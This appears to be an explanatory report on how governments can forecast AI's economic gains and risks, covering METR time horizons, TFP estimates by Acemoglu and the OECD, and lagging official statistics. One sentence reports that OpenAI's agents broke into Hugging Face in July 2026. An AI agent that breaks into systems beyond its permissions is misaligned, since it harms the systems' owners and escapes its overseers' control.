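# How Governments Can Anticipate the Economic Benefits and Safety Risks of AI

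## What is foresight in government, and why is AI a hard case?

Foresight in government is the organised study of several possible futures to improve decisions that ministers and officials make now. Governments have long used it for pensions, flood defences and energy supply, where a choice made today commits budgets for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject, and it may raise output, remove jobs and create new dangers, perhaps all within the period of one spending plan.

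Foresight draws on several methods, which produce different kinds of results. Asking what unemployment insurance will cost in the United States in 2031 helps to tell them apart. US states pay people who lose a job part of their former wage, usually for up to 26 weeks, from funds raised by taxing employers. A state whose fund runs out borrows from the federal government, so governments have to estimate the cost in advance.

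A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, in a way that anyone can later check against events. An economist forecasting the 2031 bill might estimate $50 billion, with a two-in-three chance that the true figure falls between $35 billion and $80 billion (these figures are invented). In 2032 her readers can look up what the states actually paid. If a budget office uses her number as the central projection for the official budget, it becomes the baseline.

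A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. In one scenario for 2031, AI tools might spread slowly and the cost of unemployment benefits might follow the ordinary business cycle, while in another, insurers and banks might shed most of their clerical staff within two years. Officials would then work out which state unemployment funds run dry in each scenario, an exercise called a policy stress test. Nobody expects either scenario to come true in detail, and the UK Government Office for Science has written AI scenarios that are likewise not meant as exact predictions.

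Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change. A scanner might report that unemployment claims from call-centre workers have doubled in one state, or that a large law firm has stopped taking trainees. Scanning does not produce numerical forecasts for a future year such as 2031, and most of the signs it finds do not lead to larger changes.

A distinction drawn in 1921 by the American economist Frank Knight helps in choosing among these methods. He separated risk, where people can estimate the odds, as an insurer does with house fires, from what analysts now call deep uncertainty, where they can't and often disagree even about which model of the world would produce the odds. The 2031 bill contains both. Recessions are roughly a matter of risk, because the United States has had about a dozen since the Second World War and a budget office can see how far its own past forecasts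 missed. AI has no such record. *AI's potential futures*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises its members on economic policy, includes estimates that run from a 1–7% rise in world GDP by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over decades.

As some forecasters point out, a person can put a probability on anything. But when one competent person puts 5% on mass office lay-offs by 2031 and another puts 50%, officials have no run of past cases to help them decide whom to believe. A sensible official would forecast the recession part of the bill and use scenarios for the AI part. The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit does something similar for its members. It builds scenarios around crucial uncertainties and runs collective forecasting exercises to help governments judge how probable particular disruptions are.

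### From capability to effect

Any estimate of what AI will do to the 2031 bill depends on assumptions, stated or not, about four steps. AI systems must be able to do a task, and firms must adopt them for it. Managers must then reorganise the work, since a tool that drafts letters saves little if the same people still check every letter in the same order. The fourth step is the effect on output, jobs and harm, and only the change in jobs affects the unemployment fund.

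Errors accumulate from one link to the next. Suppose an analyst has a 70% chance of judging each link correctly, and the four judgments are independent. Her chance of getting all four right is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Her final number may still be right if her mistakes cancel out, but that would be luck, and she would not know why it was right.

Governments can judge AI's capabilities correctly and still be wrong about what it does at work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two models that top its general index of AI capability.

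How productive people feel also differs from how much they produce. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. Anthropic's models had improved on a composite benchmark index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two figures measure different things, and the larger one comes from informal polls and interviews, but a ministry that used the staff's answer to estimate how much faster progress had become would overestimate it by a factor of about six.

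The last link, from job losses to unemployment insurance payments, is also hard to predict. If firms use AI mainly to avoid hiring, school-leavers and graduates would bear most of the loss. People without a recent record of earnings generally do not qualify for unemployment insurance, so unemployment could climb while payments barely moved. The economist could also forecast every job loss correctly and still get the cost wrong because Congress extended benefits, as it did in 2020.

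### Who looks ahead now

Several public bodies already do this work. Finance ministries, such as HM Treasury in London, look ahead to set taxes, spending and borrowing. Independent budget offices produce official forecasts. The UK government tests its fiscal rules against the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecast, and the US Congress measures the cost of a bill against the Congressional Budget Office's baseline. Central banks forecast inflation and employment to set interest rates, and watch for threats to the financial system.

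Science advisers, such as the UK Government Office for Science, scan for new technologies and write scenarios that help guide research funding and emergency planning. The newest foresight bodies are AI testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run capability evaluations, which are controlled tests of what an AI system can do, including dangerous things. Their findings inform security policy and the safeguards that developers put on their models.

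Testing institutes work at the capability end of the chain and budget offices at the other. Statistical agencies survey firms about adoption, but none of the bodies above works mainly on adoption or reorganisation. An official estimating the cost of unemployment insurance for 2031 therefore has to rely on testers' assessments of AI's abilities, which were not designed to forecast employment.

### Speed, and the difficulty of measuring it

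The most widely used measure of AI's speed is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. For most tasks the geometric mean of the successful times gives the length. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

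ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · ln t

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and a and b are constants that METR fits for each model. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is shorter, at e^((a − ln 4)/b).

METR explains in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and that the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

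METR estimates that the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but reported only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. This is because METR needs many failed tasks to find where success crosses 50%, and a model that solves most of the long tasks fails few.

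Estimates of how fast the horizon grows vary with who makes them and the start date they use. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. It found that the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, and every 89 days for models since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months. The growth columns below follow arithmetically from these doubling times.

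| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | about 640-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7-fold | about 20,000-fold |
| Anthropic | 4 months | 8-fold | about 33,000-fold |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 1.5 million-fold |

The spread between the lines is awkward over a single budget year and too wide to be useful over the five years to 2031. Starting from tasks of 16 hours, the slowest line reaches tasks of about five working years by 2031, and the fastest reaches about 12,000 working years, a length that has no clear meaning. Neither figure should be used in a model of unemployment claims.

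In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

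Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. He refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that they are. Difficulty for AI hardly rose from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so METR's chart probably overstates progress in that period.

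METR's newest update, published on 20 November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while work that calls for judgment lags. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

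People disagree most about how far the horizon applies to ordinary work. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and wrote that it was unclear how rising capability corresponded to real-world impact. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between the two is now plain. From company data he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Horizons projected from general capability scores are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

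Part of that gap comes from METR's design. Its human testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, and an expert who knows it would finish up to ten times faster, by the estimate Naam cites. That is not enough to explain a thirtyfold gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. But Naam reads the same company's data at the 80% level and finds much slower growth than the forecasts implied. The two findings are compatible, since a system may get much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. For the unemployment bill, the 80% figure seems the safer guide, because an employer who removes a worker needs the task done nearly every time.

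### Evidence that governments cannot see

A few companies hold much of the information a ministry would want. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, on terms that let the company remove non-public information before publication. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company did so to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a fair commercial reason and arguably a safety reason too, but it leaves a finance ministry with METR's conclusions and little means of checking them.

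Looking only at public models can give a misleading picture of AI progress. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR's estimate of faster progress draws on such internal systems. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue from released models alone that the underlying pace had not changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR's public chart still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 in August 2026, and METR warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the strongest models.

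The cause of the acceleration matters for any forecast, but it is disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible and attributes most of the speed-up, as of October, to AI itself. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Progress could become self-reinforcing if METR is right, but it should slow when spending slows if the economists are right. Outsiders cannot easily settle this while Anthropic withholds the evidence.

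Naam credits OpenAI with publishing more, but OpenAI chooses the tasks and the method, and nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis.

### Gains and dangers from the same systems

METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent that can trace a fault through a large program for eight hours is valuable to a software firm, but the same skill would help an attacker find a way into a hospital's network. A longer time horizon is therefore evidence of both economic value and risk. The OECD's ten benefits and ten risks of AI also overlap, since AI could reduce inequality or worsen it depending on who shares in the gains. The fuller report behind those lists, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, covers both productivity and more sophisticated cyberattacks.

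OpenAI's November report records both a doubling in its agents' success on research tasks and a 77% rise, from January to September, in the working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment. That rise sped up after July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

This affects even unemployment insurance. If such an attack had shut down a payment system, governments might have restricted the most capable models, and adoption would have slowed. A careful forecast of office lay-offs by 2031 would then have been wrong for a reason that no labour economist had included in the model.

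## How do economists estimate AI's productivity gains in advance?

Economists usually estimate AI's productivity gains in advance by assigning a number to each step between an AI capability and its economic effect, then multiplying the numbers. The result is an estimated gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Finance ministries watch TFP because higher TFP lets the economy and tax revenue grow without more workers or machines.

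### A formula with three inputs

Picture an economy that spends $100 on making everything it makes. The money goes on thousands of tasks, such as drafting contracts, laying bricks and answering customers' questions. Suppose AI could in principle do or speed up tasks that take $20 of the spending, a share that economists call exposure. For many of these tasks AI would cost more to install and supervise than it saves, so firms use it only for 23% of them by cost, or $4.60. On those it cuts costs by 14.4%, which saves 66 cents. The economy can now make the same things for $99.34, and output per unit of input has risen by about 0.66%:

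TFP gain ≈ exposed share × share worth automating × average cost saving

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates AI's total productivity gain over ten years. The MIT economist's first draft, circulated in April 2024, put the gain at 0.71%. He lowered it to 0.66% a month later, and both figures are in circulation. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on the draft, warned readers that 0.71% over ten years meant about 0.07% a year, and added that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been a plausible estimate.

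Acemoglu can multiply in this way because of Hulten's theorem. In competitive markets, a small improvement in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by the improvement times that activity's share of total spending. For example, a 10% saving on an activity that makes up 2% of total spending raises productivity by 0.2%.

The 20% figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in a US database of occupations by whether a 2023 language model could do them in half the time. The 14.4% cost saving is based on experiments in customer service and professional writing, where AI saved about 27% of labour time on average. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about half as large. Acemoglu thinks this may still be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check. When he allowed for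 harder tasks in his first draft, his estimate of the ten-year productivity gain fell below 0.55%.

The 23% is the weakest of the three figures. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues, and it is the share of computer vision work that was cheap enough to automate at the time. Acemoglu applied it to AI in general for a decade ahead. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF account of a December 2025 workshop, reports that the price of using certain frontier models has dropped by more than 99%. The model is only part of the cost of automation, but the share of work worth automating has probably risen.

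If exposure stays at 20% but firms automate 60% of the exposed tasks and save 30% on each, the gain becomes 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.30, or 3.6%. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States, that is about $1.1 trillion of extra output a year by the end of the decade, against $200 billion on Acemoglu's inputs. Neither set of inputs is absurd. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, modest errors grow quickly. If each input is too low by a factor of 1.5, the answer is too low by a factor of 3.4.

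*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. This is a fair criticism of what his 0.66% estimate covers. It is less damaging if the figure is read as the gain from automating existing tasks, which is what his formula measures.

### The OECD's version

OECD economists applied the same formula industry by industry. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) set out the method for the United States, and later papers extended it to other countries. For each industry, the economists multiply the gain on an exposed task, which they put at 30%, by the share of the industry's tasks that AI can speed up and by the share of firms that will use AI.

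*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) puts average exposure to AI at 48% in finance and 10–20% in construction. If adoption in both industries rises by 35 percentage points over a decade, productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.35, or 5.0%, in finance and by 1.6% in construction, assuming 15% exposure there.

The 30% comes from experiments. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, reviews seven, which show an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the studies of computer programming. Filippucci, Gal and Schief consider 30% cautious, partly because some studies report time saved and others extra output. A writer who needs 40% less time per document can produce 67% more documents in the same time, because 1/(1 − 0.4) is about 1.67. Converting every study to extra output raises the average to 57%. But all seven experiments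 had finished by the end of 2023, so a projection that runs into the mid-2030s depends on results from tools that people no longer use.

The OECD differs most from Acemoglu on adoption. He asks which tasks are worth automating, whereas the OECD economists ask how many firms will use AI to produce their goods and services ten years from now. They don't count occasional uses such as drafting an email, so their starting point is much lower. In 2024, about 3% of European firms used AI in core operations, while 14% used it for any purpose.

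Economists project AI adoption from the paths of older technologies. Ten years after each became easy to use, 23% of American firms used electricity, 40% used computers and the internet, and 60% of people used mobile phones. The phone figure counts people because nobody collected data on firms, and people can buy a phone without reorganising a business. However, official surveys in the EU and the United States show business use of AI rising by about half between 2024 and 2025. If that pace continues along the usual S-shaped curve, AI would also reach about 60%. Their central case is still the computer path. Compared with it, the phone path makes the gains about 50% larger on average, and the electricity path makes them about 40% smaller.

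For many countries, even the current rate of AI adoption is a guess. Where surveys are missing or not comparable, the team predicts adoption from digital infrastructure, skills and innovation. Its prediction for India is that 0.04% of firms use AI, while informal surveys suggest about 9.3%, one and a half times the American rate. The team runs its model with both figures.

Once economists have estimated the gain for each industry, they add up the gains, accounting for links between industries. If AI makes accountants cheaper, for example, builders who hire accountants also save money, which adds to the direct gain. But if software gets cheaper and home care does not, households and firms spend a larger share of their income on home care. This shift towards the work that has improved least, called the Baumol effect after the economist William Baumol, lowers the total gain.

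The 2024 estimate for the United States was 0.25–0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. Over ten years that compounds to between 2.5% and 6%, roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's figure. Labour productivity, or output per worker, would grow by an extra 0.4–0.9 points a year. The team's 2026 paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief), reworked the estimate for 65 American industries and raised the top of the TFP range to 0.9 points. For comparison, computers and the internet added 1–1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005.

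*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) projects that AI will add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom, but only 0.2–0.8 in Italy and Japan. The gap is partly due to industry mix, since finance, software, media, telecoms and professional services make up about a quarter of the American economy and about 15% of the Italian and Japanese ones. In its 2026 work on trade, the team found that differences in adoption mattered more than industry mix. That is encouraging for governments, which can do more about skills and data centres than about which industries they have.

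Trade complicates these estimates because a country can benefit from AI used abroad. In Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD, cheaper imports and other gains through trade could account for up to half of the total gain from AI. In a modelled scenario where one country adopts no AI while all others do, that country still buys cheaper imports, but its exporters lose sales to more productive rivals, so its real income may hardly improve.

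These figures leave out AI's harms. The OECD economists mention manipulative algorithms, addictive content and AI-enabled cyberattacks as possible losses but do not try to quantify them. They also warn against adding their estimates to an existing growth projection, since most projections already assume some technological progress.

### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small improvements, and some evidence suggests that AI's improvements are not small. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on the Economic Index, Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models. In both, AI affects tasks that account for 18–20% of wages. But people work 1.2–1.6 times as fast with AI in laboratory experiments and 9–12 times as fast in the usage data. Using the larger speedups raises the estimated annual productivity gain from 0.06 percentage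 points to between 0.7 and 1.2. People choose what to bring to a chatbot, so usage data probably over-represent the tasks where it helps most.

Even if the higher speeds are right, their value depends on how much more of the task people want done. A task that goes 1.6 times as fast takes 38% less time, and one that goes 12 times as fast takes 92% less. If nobody wants more of the task than before, the 12-fold speedup saves about two and a half times as much time as the 1.6-fold one. If people want all they can get, the same hours of work produce 1,100% more output instead of 60% more.

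Economists express this through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. When the elasticity between tasks is one half, total output follows a simple rule:

Y = 1 / (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + …)

Here s is each task's share of spending at the start, and x is the amount of the task that gets done, relative to the start. If nothing changes, every x is 1 and so is Y. Suppose AI can then do tasks that make up a quarter of spending, for free and without limit, while the people and machines on the other tasks stay where they are. The terms for the AI's tasks fall to zero, leaving Y = 1/0.75, or 1.33. Output rises by a third, and no further improvement in the AI can raise it beyond that, because the other tasks still have to be done. For example, a law firm with unlimited free research still needs someone to appear in court.

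The table shows the same quarter of tasks done at different speeds, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half and of one. Tasks replace each other more easily when the elasticity is one.

| Speed of AI on a quarter of tasks | Output gain, elasticity ½ | Output gain, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14% | 19% |
| 10 times | 29% | 78% |
| 100 times | 33% | 216% |
| Unlimited | 33% | no limit |

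With an elasticity of one half, AI that is ten times as fast delivers most of the gain that infinitely fast AI would. But extending AI to half of all tasks would raise the ceiling on that gain from 33% to 100%. Barhoumi and colleagues similarly conclude from the workshop that the share of tasks AI automates probably matters more for growth than how productive it becomes at each one.

The assumption that workers stay where they are also matters. If the workers whose tasks AI now does for free spread evenly over the remaining three-quarters of tasks, each of those tasks gets a third more labour, and output rises by 78% instead of 33%. The OECD economists prove a related result in their appendix: keeping workers in a country's fastest-improving industries lowers growth, because those industries would have to cut their prices even further to sell the extra output.

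Estimates differ on how tight the bottlenecks are. In 2024 the OECD team found that the Baumol effect could noticeably reduce the gains if demand was very inflexible and workers could not change industries, but in the 2026 version of their paper they expect the effect to stay small. Participants in the IMF workshop said the gains may also be limited by energy supply, work that needs somebody to be physically present, and the time organisations take to coordinate.

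### When AI speeds up research

Everything so far concerns a one-off gain, spread over the years that firms take to adopt AI. If AI also helped people to discover things, it could raise the growth rate itself. A standard model from the economist Charles Jones, dating from 1995, treats technology as the output of research:

g = δ × S^λ / A^β

In this equation, g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With human researchers, growth settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ/β is one half and research effort grows by 2% a year, technology grows by 1% a year.

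If AI systems instead do all the research, and doubling technology doubles the research they can do, then S grows in proportion to A and the growth rate varies with A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. With the invented values λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 19%, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the values are swapped, each doubling cuts the growth rate by 16%, and progress gradually fades.

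According to Barhoumi and colleagues, Jones (2025) stresses that aggregate growth may be modest even when productivity on automated tasks is very high, because the other tasks hold it back. Davidson and others (2026) study AI that improves AI. They find that this feedback can be strong but need not lead to explosive growth, because research has diminishing returns and someone has to check the results. Growth either stays bounded or takes off, depending on the parameters.

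Bottlenecks also limit research. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's work for free but experiments still took as long as before, the earlier arithmetic would give a third more research rather than explosive growth. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this pattern, since staff felt a much larger speed-up in their own work than was measured in the company's models.

Financial markets offer a rough outside check. If investors expected explosive growth soon, they would expect to be much richer later and would have less reason to save now, which would push up real interest rates. The IMF paper finds little sign that rates reflect this expectation, though investors could be wrong or slow to react.

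Some economists think that the research channel already shows up in official statistics. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) treat AI as both a general-purpose technology and a new way of innovating. They calculate that software products and software research contributed half of the 2% average annual growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, and half of its 1.2-point acceleration over the previous five years. But software includes much more than AI, and most of that period came before ChatGPT. According to an abstract published by the American Economic Association, earlier innovations in information technology, including machine learning, are already part of the trend, so generative AI would have to contribute more than they did to raise growth above it.

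### From faster coding to more software

Programming has been studied in more experiments than most other work, so it shows most clearly how gains on individual tasks change by the time they reach the final product. The OECD team's review includes three programming studies. In 2022, Peng and colleagues gave randomly chosen freelance developers GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and found that they finished in 56% less time. The sample was small, so the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 89%. Cui and colleagues ran randomised trials until December 2023 with developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, and found 26% more output. At Ant Group in China, Gambacorta and colleagues compared programmers with and without an AI tool, before and after its introduction, and found a gain of about 70%.

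Programmers do many things besides write code, so faster coding does not necessarily benefit customers. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

The bottleneck formula illustrates how that could happen. If coding takes up a little over a third of the work behind a release, and the rest goes no faster, then making coding 2.8 times as productive raises releases by about 30%. Reviewing and testing code are likely bottlenecks. The lack of extra downloads is harder for optimists to explain. Extra releases that nobody installs add very little to GDP, even if they raise a company's internal measures of output.

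Experiments can also mislead because, as Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, participants are often told to use the tool and trained to use it well on the task at hand. Ordinary employees may not know how to use it, or may not bother. Managers worry about reliability and unclear regulation, and the OECD economists cite evidence that few companies have moved beyond pilot projects. These economists expect gains to be slow at first and faster once firms have learned from the early adopters. If they are right, weak results in 2026 are a poorer guide to 2034 than they seem.

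### Where the estimates part company

In the three-input formula, the largest source of difference between low and high estimates is the share of exposed tasks that firms are assumed to automate. Raising that share from Acemoglu's 23% to the 60% of the mobile-phone path multiplies the gain by 2.6, while raising the saving from his 14.4% to the OECD's 30% multiplies it by 2.1. In estimates based on usage data, the main disagreement is over how much AI speeds up tasks. In growth models, it is over how well tasks can replace one another and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

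| Low estimate | High estimate | What accounts for most of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: 0.66% over ten years | Same formula with 20%, 60% and 30%: 3.6% over ten years | Share of exposed tasks that firms automate, followed by the saving on each |
| Acemoglu: about 0.07 points of TFP growth a year | Filippucci and colleagues, 2026: up to 0.9 points a year | No single input: adoption, exposure and saving per task are each about 1.5 to 3 times as high |
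| Filippucci and colleagues, electricity path: about 40% below their central case | Same authors, mobile-phone path: about 50% above it | Pace of adoption |
| Laboratory experiments, as Adhikari reports them: 0.06 points a year | Anthropic's usage data: 0.7–1.2 points a year | Speed-up on each task: 1.2–1.6 times against 9–12 times |
| A quarter of tasks ten times as fast, elasticity ½: 29% more output | The same speed-up, elasticity 1: 78% more output | How easily tasks replace one another |
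| AI does the research, and growth fades | AI does the research, and growth explodes | Whether AI's research effort outpaces the rising difficulty of new ideas |

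## Which data would show AI's economic effects early?

Estimates of AI's productivity gains depend heavily on how much work firms will automate, so the most useful early data would show which firms adopt AI and how their output and staffing change afterwards. Governments collect some of this data, but the detailed figures arrive late, and many of the faster ones are rough or belong to private companies.

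### Why official statistics lag

Survey cycles cause much of the delay. A statistical agency has to test its questions, send them out, chase firms that have not replied, check the answers and remove anything that could identify a respondent. The US Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey included questions on AI use from 2020 to 2022, and the bureau released the answers in autumn 2024. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly two years after its release, the government's most detailed survey of business AI use still mostly described the period before ChatGPT.

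*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reviews the main American data sources. The table draws on that review.

| Source | What it records | Age of the data on release |
|---|---|---|
| Annual Business Survey | Firms' use of AI, in some years only | About two years |
| Annual Integrated Economic Survey | Firms' spending on AI, from the 2025 round | Over two years (only 2023 data were out by mid-2026) |
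| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Hires, departures and pay, but not occupation | About nine months |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Jobs and pay by occupation, nothing on AI | Three to four months after the year ends |
| Current Population Survey | Employment by occupation, nothing on AI | A few weeks |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms' use of AI, every two weeks | Less than a month |

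The two fastest sources also provide the least detail. The Current Population Survey covers about 65,000 households, too few to follow a group as narrow as programmers in their early twenties. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey gets about 20,000 replies each round, and the Census Bureau has to withhold about 28% of the survey's state-level figures, mostly to protect firms' confidentiality.

Early job figures also change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates each month's job growth from a survey of employers, revises the estimate as late replies come in, and corrects it once a year against tax records. Fewer employers now reply, so the first estimates have become less precise. If AI eliminated 20,000 jobs a month, the loss would be smaller than many of these corrections. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) also reports that President Trump fired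 the head of BLS in August 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data, and that economists across the political spectrum warned that political interference could undermine confidence in the figures.

Some gains from AI never appear in economic statistics. To measure output, statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quantity and quality, which is harder for legal advice than for steel. If AI helps a law firm write better contracts for the same fee, measured output will probably stay the same. The American national accounts value most government services at what they cost to provide, so a tax office that used AI to process the same returns with half the staff would appear to produce less. Using a free chatbot to plan a household budget adds nothing to GDP. A ministry that relies on GDP to confirm the gains from AI may therefore recognize them late.

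### How new wording raised the adoption rate

From September 2023, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to use "in any of its business functions". The share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to 17%, and reached about 18% by the end of the year. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, reports that adoption under the old wording had risen by 68% in the year to September. The new wording therefore raised the figure by about the same proportion as a year of actual growth in adoption.

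The jump was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. The industries probably differ because a furniture maker may use AI to write adverts and answer emails but not to make furniture, while a law firm that drafts with AI could answer yes to either question. Multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 therefore wouldn't make them comparable with the new ones, because it would raise manufacturing too little and professional services too much. If an official had made 15% adoption the trigger for a policy review, the change in the survey question alone would have started it.

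Adoption rates also depend on what a survey counts. Late in 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. Allen attributes much of the difference to firm size. If only the 0.9% of American firms with 250 or more employees used AI, 56% of workers would still work at a firm that used it.

Neither figure is ideal for estimating productivity. The 18% figure gives a corner shop the same weight as Walmart, while the 78% figure includes every Walmart employee if just one office uses AI. The formula in the previous section requires the share of work that firms do with AI, which none of the three surveys measures.

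### Indicators that arrive sooner

Surveys of firms measure AI adoption well, and the Census Bureau also asks firms in its survey whether they expect to use AI within six months. At the start of 2025 about 9% expected to, and by the end of June the adoption rate had reached that level.

Surveys of firms are much weaker on effects. More than 95% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their headcount, and the rest were split about equally between increases and decreases. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 90% saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the past three years, but only about 40% expected none over the next three. Allen notes that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure. Goldschlag expects the answers to get worse with time,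 because a firm that has also changed its software and management over years of using AI can no longer tell which change altered its headcount.

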